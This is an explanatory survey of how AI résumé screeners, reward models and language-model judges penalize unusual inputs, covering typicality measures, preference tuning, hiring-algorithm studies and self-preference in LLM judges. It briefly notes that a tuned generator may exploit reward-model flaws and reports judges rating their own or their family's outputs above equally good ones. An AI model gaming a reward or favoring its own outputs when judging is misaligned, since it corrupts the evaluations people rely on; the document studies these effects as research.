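# Penalties for Atypical Inputs in AI Rankers, Reward Models and Generators

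## What typicality means and how a penalty is detected

An AI system applies an atypicality penalty when it gives an unusual item a lower score, rank or output probability than a usual item of equal quality. For example, two résumés for the same accounting job might describe the same degree, license, six years of work and results. The first uses the usual form, listing jobs by date with bullet points under each. The second uses paragraphs grouped by kind of work. An employer who cares only about qualifications has no reason to prefer either. If screening software gives the first 82 points and the second 74, and similar gaps appear across many such pairs, the software is penalizing the unusual form.

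Two items like these, equal in quality but different in typicality or surface form, make a matched pair. Chen and Xiao (2026) built such pairs from résumés in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each candidate's résumé in five forms: bullet points, a padded version with redundant summaries, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and text with the kind of damage that document-conversion software causes. An automatic check discarded any version that changed the facts, and 505 of the 510 passed.

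### Rankers, reward models and generators

The résumé screener is a ranker, a system that orders or filters candidates. The candidates may be job applicants or documents in a search index, so a ranker can penalize a person or a text. A reward model is trained on human or AI preferences to give a numerical score to a response, usually a chatbot's answer. It penalizes texts, and its scores are then used to train other models. A generator produces text or images and assigns some probability to every output it could produce. It penalizes a possible output by giving it a low probability, so a good but unusual answer almost never appears and nobody sees it rejected.

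Whether a ranker can penalize an unusual item depends on what information it uses. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) examines a recruitment system whose matching step ignores the timing and continuity of employment. A career gap therefore cannot lower the match, and an irregular path may even raise it by adding skills and experiences to match against. This argument is based on the system's design, not on measured scores. The recruiter who reads the results can still mark the candidate down.

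### Measures of typicality

Typicality is how common or expected an item is relative to a stated reference, such as a training set or a language model's probabilities. The word comes from cognitive science: a sparrow is a typical bird and a penguin an atypical one. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, carry the idea over to image and text classifiers, with the training data as the reference. For an input x and possible classes y, they define atypicality as

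a(x) = −max over y of log P(x | y)

where P(x | y) is the probability density of that input among examples of class y. An image that would be improbable as a dog, as a cat and as everything else gets a high value. Distance offers a simpler measure: an input is atypical if even its nearest neighbor in the training data is far away. Neither measure requires the item to come from outside the data altogether. Penguins may well be in the training set, only in small numbers.

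For text, the crudest measure of typicality is word frequency, which counts how often each word occurs in a large collection and ignores context. "Refrigerator" is an ordinary word, but it is a strange way to continue "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", an example from *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). "Blue", "green" and "clear" are all more likely. A language model captures this by giving each possible next word a probability that depends on the words before it. In practice, the model uses tokens, which are often fragments of words. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text, and its logarithm is the text's log-likelihood.

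Log-likelihood falls with every added word, so a long ordinary text can score lower than a short bizarre one. Perplexity corrects for length. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model assigns the four words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word were one of four equally likely choices. Replacing the last word with a more surprising one, with probability 1/1,024, lowers the product to 1/65,536 and quadruples the perplexity to 16.

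Each of these numbers depends on the reference used as well as on the text. A clause from a lease has low perplexity under a model trained on contracts and much higher perplexity under one trained on casual chat. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of biases in reward models, measures how far a response's likelihood under one language model departs from a baseline across several models. The difference identifies text that is typical for that particular model, rather than text that is easy for any model to predict. A claim that a system penalizes "unusual" writing is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reference.

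### Unusual, poor and minority

Low perplexity means that a model could predict the text, but it does not guarantee that the text is true or useful. A common misconception in fluent prose, for example, is typical and wrong. Unusual items are often bad, but a new and correct proof is also unusual. A text full of typing errors has high perplexity and deserves a low mark for spelling.

Being unusual is also different from belonging to a minority group. Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, points out that disabled people differ so much from one another that many are outliers even among disabled people. Machine learning works by finding patterns, and developers often treat outliers as noise. In her example, 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled, compete for 20 interviews. Equal selection rates for disabled and non-disabled applicants would require interviewing one disabled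 person. But five applicants who use screen readers or magnifiers might all lose out because a poorly accessible online test records their slow response times. Interviewing one other disabled applicant would meet the requirement and hide the exclusion of these five.

Tests for group bias can find none without checking how a model treats unusual form. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four large language models (LLMs) with 210 résumés, holding qualifications fixed and varying names that signal race, ethnicity or caste, and found little or no bias. A screener could pass this test and still mark down a résumé with an odd structure. Group effects can also favor a historically disadvantaged group. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that some models favored Black and women candidates for software engineering jobs.

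### Holding quality fixed

Typical items may score higher even without a penalty for atypical ones, because typicality and quality are usually correlated. In *BRAND*, a database of people's ratings of brands, familiarity and liking correlate at 0.73. Familiarity may cause some of that liking, but good products also sell well and so become familiar. The correlation alone cannot separate these two effects.

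A correlation between typicality and score can suggest a penalty where none exists or miss a real one. Suppose applicants with unusual résumés are, on average, five points weaker, and a ranker scores only qualifications. Their scores will average five points lower even though the ranker applies no penalty. If they are instead five points stronger and the ranker deducts five points for unusual form, the average scores will be equal and the correlation won't show the penalty.

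Castleman and colleagues give a formal version of the remedy. For a given job, they divide a candidate's attributes into relevant and irrelevant ones. A candidate who has all of another's relevant attributes and some more should win, and candidates with identical relevant attributes should tie. To build equal pairs, the researchers copy a résumé, reword it without changing the qualifications, and add different demographic signals to each copy. A screener that prefers one copy has either used irrelevant information or chosen arbitrarily. They acknowledge that the division is an idealization. For a copywriting job, the résumé's prose is evidence of skill, so a pair that differs in wording may no longer be equal.

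When people have already rated the items, researchers can compare items with the same rating. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 6,874 pairs of chatbot responses in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. This is a looser control than writing pairs specifically for the experiment, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable.

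Even a perfect single pair proves little, because some systems are inconsistent. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) includes a baseline in which GPT-4 compared a résumé with an exact copy of itself. In 30% of trials, the model ranked one of the two higher. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but a test for a penalty still has to show that the system consistently disfavors the unusual item, beyond the differences that identical items produce.

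Chen and Xiao found that a model's choice between candidates often changes with the form of their résumés, but their results don't establish that the model favors one form. They scored each résumé separately, derived a winner for each pair of candidates, and then checked whether the winner changed when both résumés switched to another form. The switch changed 29.6% of decisions for Llama-3.1-8B, the language model that most often scored the stronger candidate higher (78.1% of the time), and 41.4% for Mistral-7B. A changed decision may correct an earlier mistake, and because both candidates switch form together, one cannot tell from these percentages which form the model scores higher. To find a penalty, one would compare the same candidate's scores across forms and look for lower scores in the less usual ones.

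Lower accuracy on atypical inputs does not by itself show a penalty. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that classifiers were less accurate and more overconfident on such inputs, but an inaccurate score may be too high as easily as too low. A model's stated opinions do not show how it scores inputs either. In *BiasLab* (2026), the answers of all ten models tested leaned toward the view that candidates with employment gaps perform as well as others, but agreeing with that statement is a different task from scoring a résumé with a gap.

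### The Bradley–Terry model and preference tuning

Reward models need separate treatment because they never observe quality directly. They learn from comparisons, in which a person or another model sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write as

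P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response and y_l the other. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers y_w to y_l. The function r gives each response its reward, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in rewards into a probability. With equal rewards, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred; a one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts r to make the raters' choices in the data as probable as possible.

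The probabilities in this formula depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy and not an absolute measuring device. Tests for a penalty should therefore compare responses to the same prompt.

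Whatever sways the raters can also enter r. Zhang and colleagues express the possibility that typicality is one such influence as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

The first term is the real usefulness of the response. The second is its log-likelihood under a reference model π_ref, weighted by α. The reference model here is a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. The last term is noise. The typicality weight α is how much the score rises per unit of log-likelihood when quality is held fixed, and the researchers' estimates from their matched pairs were positive. For example, if α = 0.5 and two equally useful responses have log-likelihoods that differ by 2, the more typical one gets an extra point of reward, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will choose it about 73% of the time.

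Preference tuning then trains a generator to produce responses that earn high rewards. The usual objective is to choose the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

E is the average over prompts x from the training set and responses y that the model itself produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the model's own responses, and it equals zero when the two models agree. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Liu and colleagues explain that without this term, the generator may drift into exploiting flaws in the reward model. Zhang and colleagues use the base model as the reference in their analysis, but according to Lambert, developers most often use a version that has already learned to follow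 instructions.

The KL term heavily penalizes responses that have low probability under the reference model. This complicates the idea of a penalty in a generator, because unusual responses are improbable under that model by definition, and their rarity alone is not evidence of a penalty. Comparing the model before and after tuning shows whether unusual responses have become rarer even when they are as good as typical ones.

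### Familiarity in human judgment

Psychology offers reasons to expect α to be above zero. The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like something more after repeated encounters with it, even when they bring no reward. *Stimulus Threat and Exposure Context Modulate the Effect of Mere Exposure* reviews evidence of the effect for abstract shapes, faces and people, along with two explanations. One is that repetition makes a new thing seem less threatening. The other is processing fluency, which *Processing Bias* (2019) defines as the subjective ease or difficulty of completing a mental task. Repetition makes things easier to process, and people tend to like what they process easily. An item can also be easy to process when a person has never seen it before. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) cites studies in which people prefer prototypical objects, and a 2004 model by Reber and colleagues in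 which liking rises steadily with ease of processing.

The effects have limits. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, found that repetition raised ratings of neutral and mildly pleasant smells but did not change ratings of unpleasant or very pleasant ones. In *Exposure Is Not Enough*, repeated faces became much more appealing when participants saw them consciously (d = 0.86, in standard deviations), but not when the experimenters suppressed them from awareness. An experiment with 24 participants in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* found a preference for easily processed portraits but no effect of mere exposure. Smells, faces and portraits also differ from chatbot answers, which a rater reads once and judges against instructions, so preference data are needed to test whether the same tendencies shape those judgments.

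## Hiring models trained on past and current employees

The hiring-software company pymetrics built its screening models using data from people who already held the job. Applicants played online games intended to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning ability. For each client, the company trained a classifier to distinguish the game records of at least 50 current employees in the role from random records in its database. The classifier scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and the software recommended those above 0.5. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), employers influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples.

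The score measured resemblance to those employees, so it was a form of typicality with the employees as the reference. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of employees and database records would give a style of play x the score

p(x) = f_E(x) / (f_E(x) + f_D(x))

where f_E(x) is how common the style is among employees and f_D(x) is how common it is in the database. A style found in 6% of employees and 2% of the database would score 0.75. With the two figures reversed, it would score 0.25. Rarity alone does no harm: a style found in 0.2% of employees and 0.1% of the database would still score 0.67.

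Fifty people are a small sample, however. If one good employee in 100 plays in a certain way, there is about a 60% chance that a group of 50 will include no one who does. That style then appears only among the random records, so the classifier may score it low, even though the employer has no evidence that people who play that way do the job worse. Real classifiers can reduce this problem by generalizing from similar players, but they can't eliminate it.

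Older screening software rejected unusual applicants through explicit rules, such as requiring a degree or no gaps in employment. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Among employers, 88% agreed that their hiring process screened out qualified high-skill candidates who did not match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% agreed for middle-skill candidates. These are employers' opinions of their own systems, and the survey did not test how well the rejected candidates would have done the job.

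### Systemic rejection

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, covering December 2018 to December 2022. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applications. The researchers treat a missing recommendation as a rejection, because a position drew 2,404 applications on average and employers could hardly read them all.

They looked for systemic rejection, in which one applicant is turned down for every position they apply to. Some of this happens by chance. If k positions recommend shares s₁ to s_k of their applicants and decide independently, the chance that all of them reject a given person is

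(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants and the decisions were independent, about 3% of people with four applications and 0.02% of people with ten would get no recommendation. The observed rates were 10% and 4%. The researchers calculated their own independence baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate exceeded it for every number of applications. The four-application figure is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people, while the ten-application figure covers only 522, about 21 of whom got no recommendation.

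The models had a lot in common. Twelve of the games were the same for all positions, and pymetrics stored an applicant's results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. Models that gave similar weight to the same results would therefore make similar decisions. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, although few people applied to two employers that shared one.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The reanalysis counted résumés with the same name and key characteristics as one applicant. Of the 124 fictitious applicants with ten applications, 3.2% received no callback, against a baseline of 6.4%. Across all numbers of applications, the results were consistent with independent decisions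 (p = 0.69). Although the raw rates in the two datasets are similar, at 3.2% and 4%, the companies in the experiment turned down about three-quarters of applications, so chance alone would leave many of its applicants without a callback.

The contrast is weaker evidence against shared software than it appears, because Kline and his colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Even employers with entirely separate methods would tend to reject the same weak candidates, so their decisions would also depart from the baseline.

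Frequent applicants may also differ from everyone else, because people usually stop applying once they find a job. The group with ten applications could contain too many people with only rejections, even if every decision were independent.

A simulation in the same study avoids this second problem. The researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 models, whether or not they had applied for those jobs. They received results for 939. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models, or about 11%. Someone who plays differently from employees in one role may well play like employees in another.

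Applying for 495 jobs is unrealistic, so the researchers also ran a version that limited each person to models that had at least one applicant in common with the models that really scored that person. Applicants had to try 25 models before the share rejected by all of them fell below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions were independent. The decisions therefore overlap even when applicants do not choose how often to apply, although differences in ability could still explain part of the overlap.

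The study did not test whether the rejected applicants were atypical, and it had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. The people rejected everywhere may have included both capable but unusual applicants and ordinary players who scored slightly below 0.5 each time. To distinguish these groups, a study would have to define an outlier, then compare rejection rates among equally able people whose game records lie at different distances from the rest.

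The researchers also compared selection rates by race. US guidelines treat a rate below four-fifths of the most selected group's rate as a warning sign if the difference is statistically significant. No racial group fell below that threshold when all positions were combined, but this hid disparities in individual positions. Black applicants fell below it in 10.6% of positions and Asian applicants in 5.3%, although pymetrics had adjusted its models to prevent such gaps.

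### The dispute over algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Its critics fear that if a model misjudges someone, each employer using it will repeat the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of jobs does not depend on how many algorithms employers use. If the first firm hires its top candidate, the next firm has to choose from those who remain and hires the runner-up. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work either way.

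They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person. If the firms share a ranking, C comes last and ends up jobless in two of the six possible orders. If each firm has its own ranking, C ends up jobless in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings. When all rankings are equally likely, C's risk is one-third either way.

One could object that pymetrics decided who would reach a human recruiter, and that fewer people pass this screen when the models agree. Hedden and Raghavan answer that passing a screen is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. This is a fair point about the total number of people shut out, but it doesn't show that the right people are hired. They accept that shared and separate algorithms would probably exclude different people, and a capable person whom the shared model misjudges is still worse off, even if someone else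 gains.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm would exclude the same people year after year, because a decent algorithm would respond to new credentials and recent performance. The pymetrics system was less responsive because it kept game results fixed for up to 330 days. A rejected applicant could gain a qualification during that time without changing the record that the models scored.

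They take more seriously the objection that an employer who always picks the candidate with the best estimate learns nothing about the people passed over, and so never discovers which low estimates were wrong. Computer scientists describe this as too much exploitation (choosing what looks best now) and too little exploration (trying uncertain options to learn about them).

Hedden and Raghavan model the problem as a long series of choices between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picks the option with the better record so far. If the better option happens to fail early and everyone sees the same record, people may abandon it for good. If people instead belong to separate groups that keep their own records, one group may continue to try it. In simulations of 1,000 choices, dividing people into more groups made it more likely that the combined evidence would identify the better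 option. They also prove that separate records have this advantage over a shared one whenever the series is long enough.

Two firms can't employ the same person, so most firms must go further down the list, which limits the damage. But in a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms with separate information chose better candidates than firms that all had the same limited information. Firms chose best when they pooled all their separate information into one shared estimate, so using a single algorithm is not harmful in itself. Pooling may be impractical, though, because someone would have to collect every firm's judgments.

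### Shrinkage toward the average

Even an employer who has no prejudice and knows the true averages can give an unfamiliar applicant a low estimate, because unfamiliar evidence is harder to interpret. A recruiter may know exactly what a degree from the local university involves but have only a rough idea of what a foreign degree involves.

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out the standard model. A test score equals true skill plus random noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The best estimate of a person's skill is then

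estimate = (1 − γ) × average skill + γ × test score

γ = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of noise)

γ is the test's reliability. If the test has no noise, γ is 1 and the employer's estimate equals the score. As the noise grows, γ falls toward 0 and the estimate moves toward the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Economists call it statistical discrimination when an employer treats people differently because of such inferences, without disliking them.

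Suppose skill has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so its variance is 100. Ana and Ben both score 70. Ana's profile is familiar, and the noise in her score has a standard deviation of 5, or a variance of 25. Her γ is 100/125 = 0.8, and her estimated skill is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 70 = 66. Ben's profile is unfamiliar, and the noise in his score has a standard deviation of 15, or a variance of 225. His γ is 100/325, about 0.31, and his estimated skill is about 56. An employer who interviews everyone with an estimate of at least 60 would interview Ana but not Ben.

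The effect reverses for scores below the mean. If both had scored 30, Ana's estimate would be 34 and Ben's about 44, because the employer has less reason to trust Ben's low score. A cutoff of 40 would reject only Ana.

Shrinkage also produces an atypicality penalty in the strict sense, between people of equal quality, but it penalizes only good unusual applicants and favors weak ones. Among applicants whose true skill is 70, those with familiar profiles receive an average estimate of 66 and those with unfamiliar profiles about 56. Among applicants whose true skill is 30, those with unfamiliar profiles receive the higher estimates.

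Aigner and Cain assumed that employers pay each worker according to estimated skill. When scores are unreliable, skilled workers then lose pay and unskilled workers gain it. These losses and gains balance, so two groups with equal average skill earn equal average pay. Partly for this reason, Aigner and Cain doubted that such theories explain much of the discrimination in labor markets.

Shrinkage harms unfamiliar applicants most when an employer takes only a few people from the top, because these applicants rarely get estimates above a high cutoff, and anyone below it gets nothing. To reach an estimate of 60, someone with a profile like Ana's needs a test score of 62.5, while someone with a profile like Ben's needs 82.5. If both groups are equally skilled on average, about 13% of familiar applicants pass a cutoff of 60, compared with fewer than 4% of unfamiliar applicants. With a lenient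 cutoff of 40, about 87% of familiar applicants and 96% of unfamiliar applicants pass.

Using the same rule for everyone doesn't solve the problem. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) considers a test with three results. A 1 proves an applicant is unqualified, a 3 proves they are qualified, and a 2 reveals nothing. Suppose two groups contain the same share of qualified people, but the test gives a definite answer for 80% of one group and 40% of the other. If the employer hires only those with a 3, 80% of qualified people in the first group get jobs, compared with 40% in the second. If the employer also hires those with a 2, every qualified person gets a job, but so do 20% of unqualified people in the first group and 60% in the second.

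No mixture of these policies makes both error rates equal across the groups, even if the employer treats a 2 differently in each group, because the share of qualified people hired plus the share of unqualified people rejected is always 1.8 in the first group and 1.4 in the second. Better information about the second group would narrow the gap, and an employer can get some by interviewing people whose prospects are uncertain.

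### An exploration bonus for unfamiliar applicants

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested this idea on records from a Fortune 500 company. The company received 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. Its recruiters rejected about 95% of them at the résumé stage. The study examined which applicants two kinds of algorithm would have chosen to interview instead.

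The first algorithm used supervised learning, which means training on past examples with known outcomes, in this case applicants the company had interviewed before 2018. It estimated each new applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed and selected those with the highest estimates. After every 100 applicants, the researchers added new outcomes to its training data.

The second algorithm started from the same estimates but followed an upper-confidence-bound rule, which ranks people by how good they could plausibly be. Its score was

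score = estimated chance of being hired + w × B(x)

B(x) = √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x lists an applicant's characteristics, such as degrees, work history and race, x̄ lists their averages, and V measures how much they varied in the training data. B(x) is large when an applicant differs from the average in ways that the training data rarely covered, and it shrinks as similar people enter the data. B(x) therefore measures atypicality, and the rule adds points for it. Li and colleagues set the weight w at 1.96, the usual value for a 95% confidence interval.

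Such a rule helps Ben more than Ana. With scores of 70, their estimates were 66 for Ana and about 56 for Ben. The remaining uncertainty about their skill has a standard deviation of about 4.5 for Ana and 8.3 for Ben. Adding 1.96 standard deviations to each estimate gives Ana 74.8 and Ben 72.5, which cuts her lead from almost 10 points to just over 2. If both had scored 62, Ben would rank first, with 70.0 to her 68.4. If the employer interviews several people like Ben and learns to read their profiles as accurately as Ana's, the next such applicant with a score of 70 will get an estimate of 66 and will no longer need the larger bonus.

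The two algorithms chose very different people than the recruiters did. In the table, hiring yield is the percentage of selected applicants whom the company would hire after an interview.

| Method of selection | Black and Hispanic share of those selected | Hiring yield |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| Upper-confidence-bound rule | 24.3% | 27% |

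Both algorithms had much higher yields than the recruiters and selected more women. Supervised learning cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half, while the exploration bonus more than doubled it, with an estimated yield five percentage points lower than supervised learning's. That gap may partly reflect the exploration itself, since the rule deliberately selects people who may turn out to be weaker in order to learn about them.

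These shares do not by themselves show that supervised learning penalized unusual people, because race is not the same as atypicality. Applicants whom the company interviewed allow a more direct comparison. When the two algorithms disagreed about these applicants, those favored only by the upper-confidence-bound rule did at least as well as those favored only by supervised learning. Supervised learning had therefore ranked some people lower even though they were about as likely to be hired, as it would if it penalized atypicality.

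The bonus also depends on which characteristics are included in the data. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender, the Black and Hispanic share under the upper-confidence-bound rule fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Asian applicants made up more than half of the pool, so being Asian had counted as a common trait and lowered their bonus. Without that information, their less common education and work histories made them more atypical.

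### Outcomes for people never interviewed

Nobody knows whether the company would have hired the applicants its recruiters chose not to interview. Some developers avoid this problem by training a model to predict the recruiters' decisions, or by counting everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure. Either method teaches the model to repeat past rejections, including mistaken ones. Li and colleagues trained their models only on people with known outcomes, but they still had to estimate what would have happened to the other applicants in order to judge the results.

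The yields for the two algorithms in the table come from reweighting. Suppose an algorithm selects 20 applicants with similar records and the recruiters had interviewed only one of them. That person's outcome then counts for all 20. This works if recruiters did not pick the best of the 20 using information missing from the data. Li and colleagues consider this plausible, because recruiters had not met the applicants at this stage and mostly saw the same standardized fields.

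They could also check it, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could recognize talent that the data missed, the company would probably have hired a larger share of the people whom strict recruiters sent to interview, but it did not.

The random assignment also allowed a test that needed no reweighting. Some applicants got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. Among these borderline applicants, those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to be hired than those with low scores. Those with high upper-confidence-bound scores were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while those with high supervised-learning scores were less likely to be.

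The algorithms could add an applicant's outcome to their training data only if recruiters had interviewed that applicant. If the upper-confidence-bound rule selected 50 theater majors and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from only those five. Its uncertainty about theater majors then stayed high, and it kept giving them large bonuses for longer than it would in live use. For the same reason, the 24.3% figure may overstate the share of Black and Hispanic applicants that a company would see in practice.

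The other limit is using hiring as the measure of quality. Hiring depends on interviewers, who may mark down unusual candidates, and a model that predicts their decisions will learn to do the same. Job performance would be a better standard, although managers' ratings can be biased too. The company had such ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, too few to train a reliable model.

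## Language models that judge résumés and written answers

The pymetrics classifiers and the algorithms that Li and colleagues tested learned from hiring records. A large language model can screen applicants without such records. An employer gives it a job description and a résumé and asks for a score or a decision. Developers use the same method, called LLM-as-a-judge, to grade chatbot answers, compare models and produce preference data for training. When a language model screens applicants, what counts as typical depends on the text it learned from instead of on one company's staff. A penalty for unusual writing could therefore affect an applicant at every employer that uses the model.

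### How a language model gives a verdict

A judge can compare two texts and pick the better one, give a single text a score, or go through a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria. In comparisons, researchers often read the verdict from the model's probabilities instead of its words. If the judge gives the answer "A" a probability of 0.6 and the answer "B" a probability of 0.2, then

score of A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75

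In a test with 210 résumés, Roy and colleagues found that the models' numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than their pass-or-fail decisions did. When the models compared two résumés, the order influenced their choice.

Order effects can be large. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared pairs of chatbot responses twice, with the order swapped the second time. The winner changed in 55.4% of cases. Indecision alone cannot explain this, because if a judge picks a given response with probability p each time, regardless of its position, the two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. Some judges must have been influenced by position, and overall the judges favored the response that came first. Researchers usually run both orders and average the results, so conflicting verdicts count as a tie.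 This removes the effect of position but also hides any real preference in the tied pairs.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Self-preference is a language model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. It appears even when nobody tells the judge who wrote what. One proposed explanation, the familiarity hypothesis, is that judges favor text with low perplexity, meaning text they predict well. A model writes by repeatedly picking words to which it gives a high probability, so its own text has low perplexity when it acts as the judge. It would therefore favor that text without having to recognize it. Self-preference would then be one result of a broader atypicality penalty, which would also affect people whose writing the model predicts poorly.

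*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first released in 2024) tested this idea with models that are now old. The data came from Chatbot Arena, where users see two models' responses to the same query and vote for the better one. The judges were eight models that had also written some of the responses.

GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference. It agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's. The bias score is the difference between these two rates, 0.52. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave a list, while GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's list, but GPT-4 preferred its own response.

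Some of this gap may reflect the quality of GPT-4's responses, which users preferred in 88% of these pairs. Suppose GPT-4's response was really better in 97 of every 100 pairs, and users voted for the worse response 10% of the time. They would vote for the other model's response in about 12 pairs, and roughly 10 of those votes would be mistakes. A perfect judge would disagree with the mistaken votes and so score 0.78 on this measure of bias.

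To test whether familiarity explains self-preference, Wataoka and his coauthors grouped pairs by how much the two responses differed in perplexity, then compared how often the judge and the users preferred the first response. Four of the six models tested favored the more predictable, lower-perplexity response more strongly than users did. At similar differences in perplexity, these four chose a response about equally often whether or not they had written it, which is consistent with that explanation. The test left out GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities.

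### Likelihood and family preference

Awuni and colleagues studied a related tendency of judges to favor responses from their own model family. Judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compared responses to 194 prompts, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge evaluated its own responses.

The study also accounts for unequal response quality by comparing different judges' scores for the same responses. In each comparison, the two responses share one point. The Yi judge gave Yi responses 0.497 points on average, while the other three judges gave the same responses 0.421, so the Yi judge gave its own family an extra 7.6 percentage points. This difference doesn't show up in the Yi judge's scores alone, because it gave other families' responses a similar average of 0.501. The Gemma judge gave its own family an extra 8.4 percentage points, Qwen 7.6 and Llama 3.4.

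Responses from the judge's own family were also much more predictable to it. Their average log-probability was −0.69 per token (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for other responses. The researchers then fitted a regression to see how much of the family preference remained after adjusting for likelihood. Having a judge from the same family raised a response's odds of winning by about 35% before the adjustment and about 12% after it. The regression coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

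The same regression gives a rough estimate of the typicality weight in these judges. When a response's likelihood advantage over its opponent fell by one standard deviation, its log-odds of winning fell by 0.144. In an otherwise even contest, that would lower its chance of winning from 50% to about 46%. The regression adjusted for response length and each model family's overall strength, but not for the quality of individual responses, and the more predictable responses may also have been better.

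Adjusting for human ratings, which were available for part of the data, did not reduce the family preference. These ratings were noisy, since the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. Awuni and colleagues describe the 61% as a statistical association and do not claim that familiarity causes that share of the preference. Showing a cause would require changing how predictable a response is without changing its quality.

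### Self-preference among predictable outputs

If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the bias should disappear among outputs that the judge finds equally predictable. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for it among the most predictable outputs. A program can check the answers in two of their three benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (programming problems with tests) and IFEval (instructions such as avoiding commas). For the third, HealthBench, which covers medical conversations, they used a majority vote of five models in place of a verified answer.

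They measured how often a judge marks a criterion as met when the output fails it. They divided this error rate on the judge's own outputs by the rate on outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For nine models whose perplexities they could compute, they also calculated the ratio within the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to each judge. Finally, they asked each judge whether it had written an output and split its own outputs by the answer.

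| Benchmark | Most predictable quarter | Judge recognized its output | Judge did not recognize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

Self-preference remained clearly in code, barely in medical conversations, and not at all in instruction following. The control is loose because a judge's own outputs may still be more predictable than the others within the same quarter. The other three quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable ratios.

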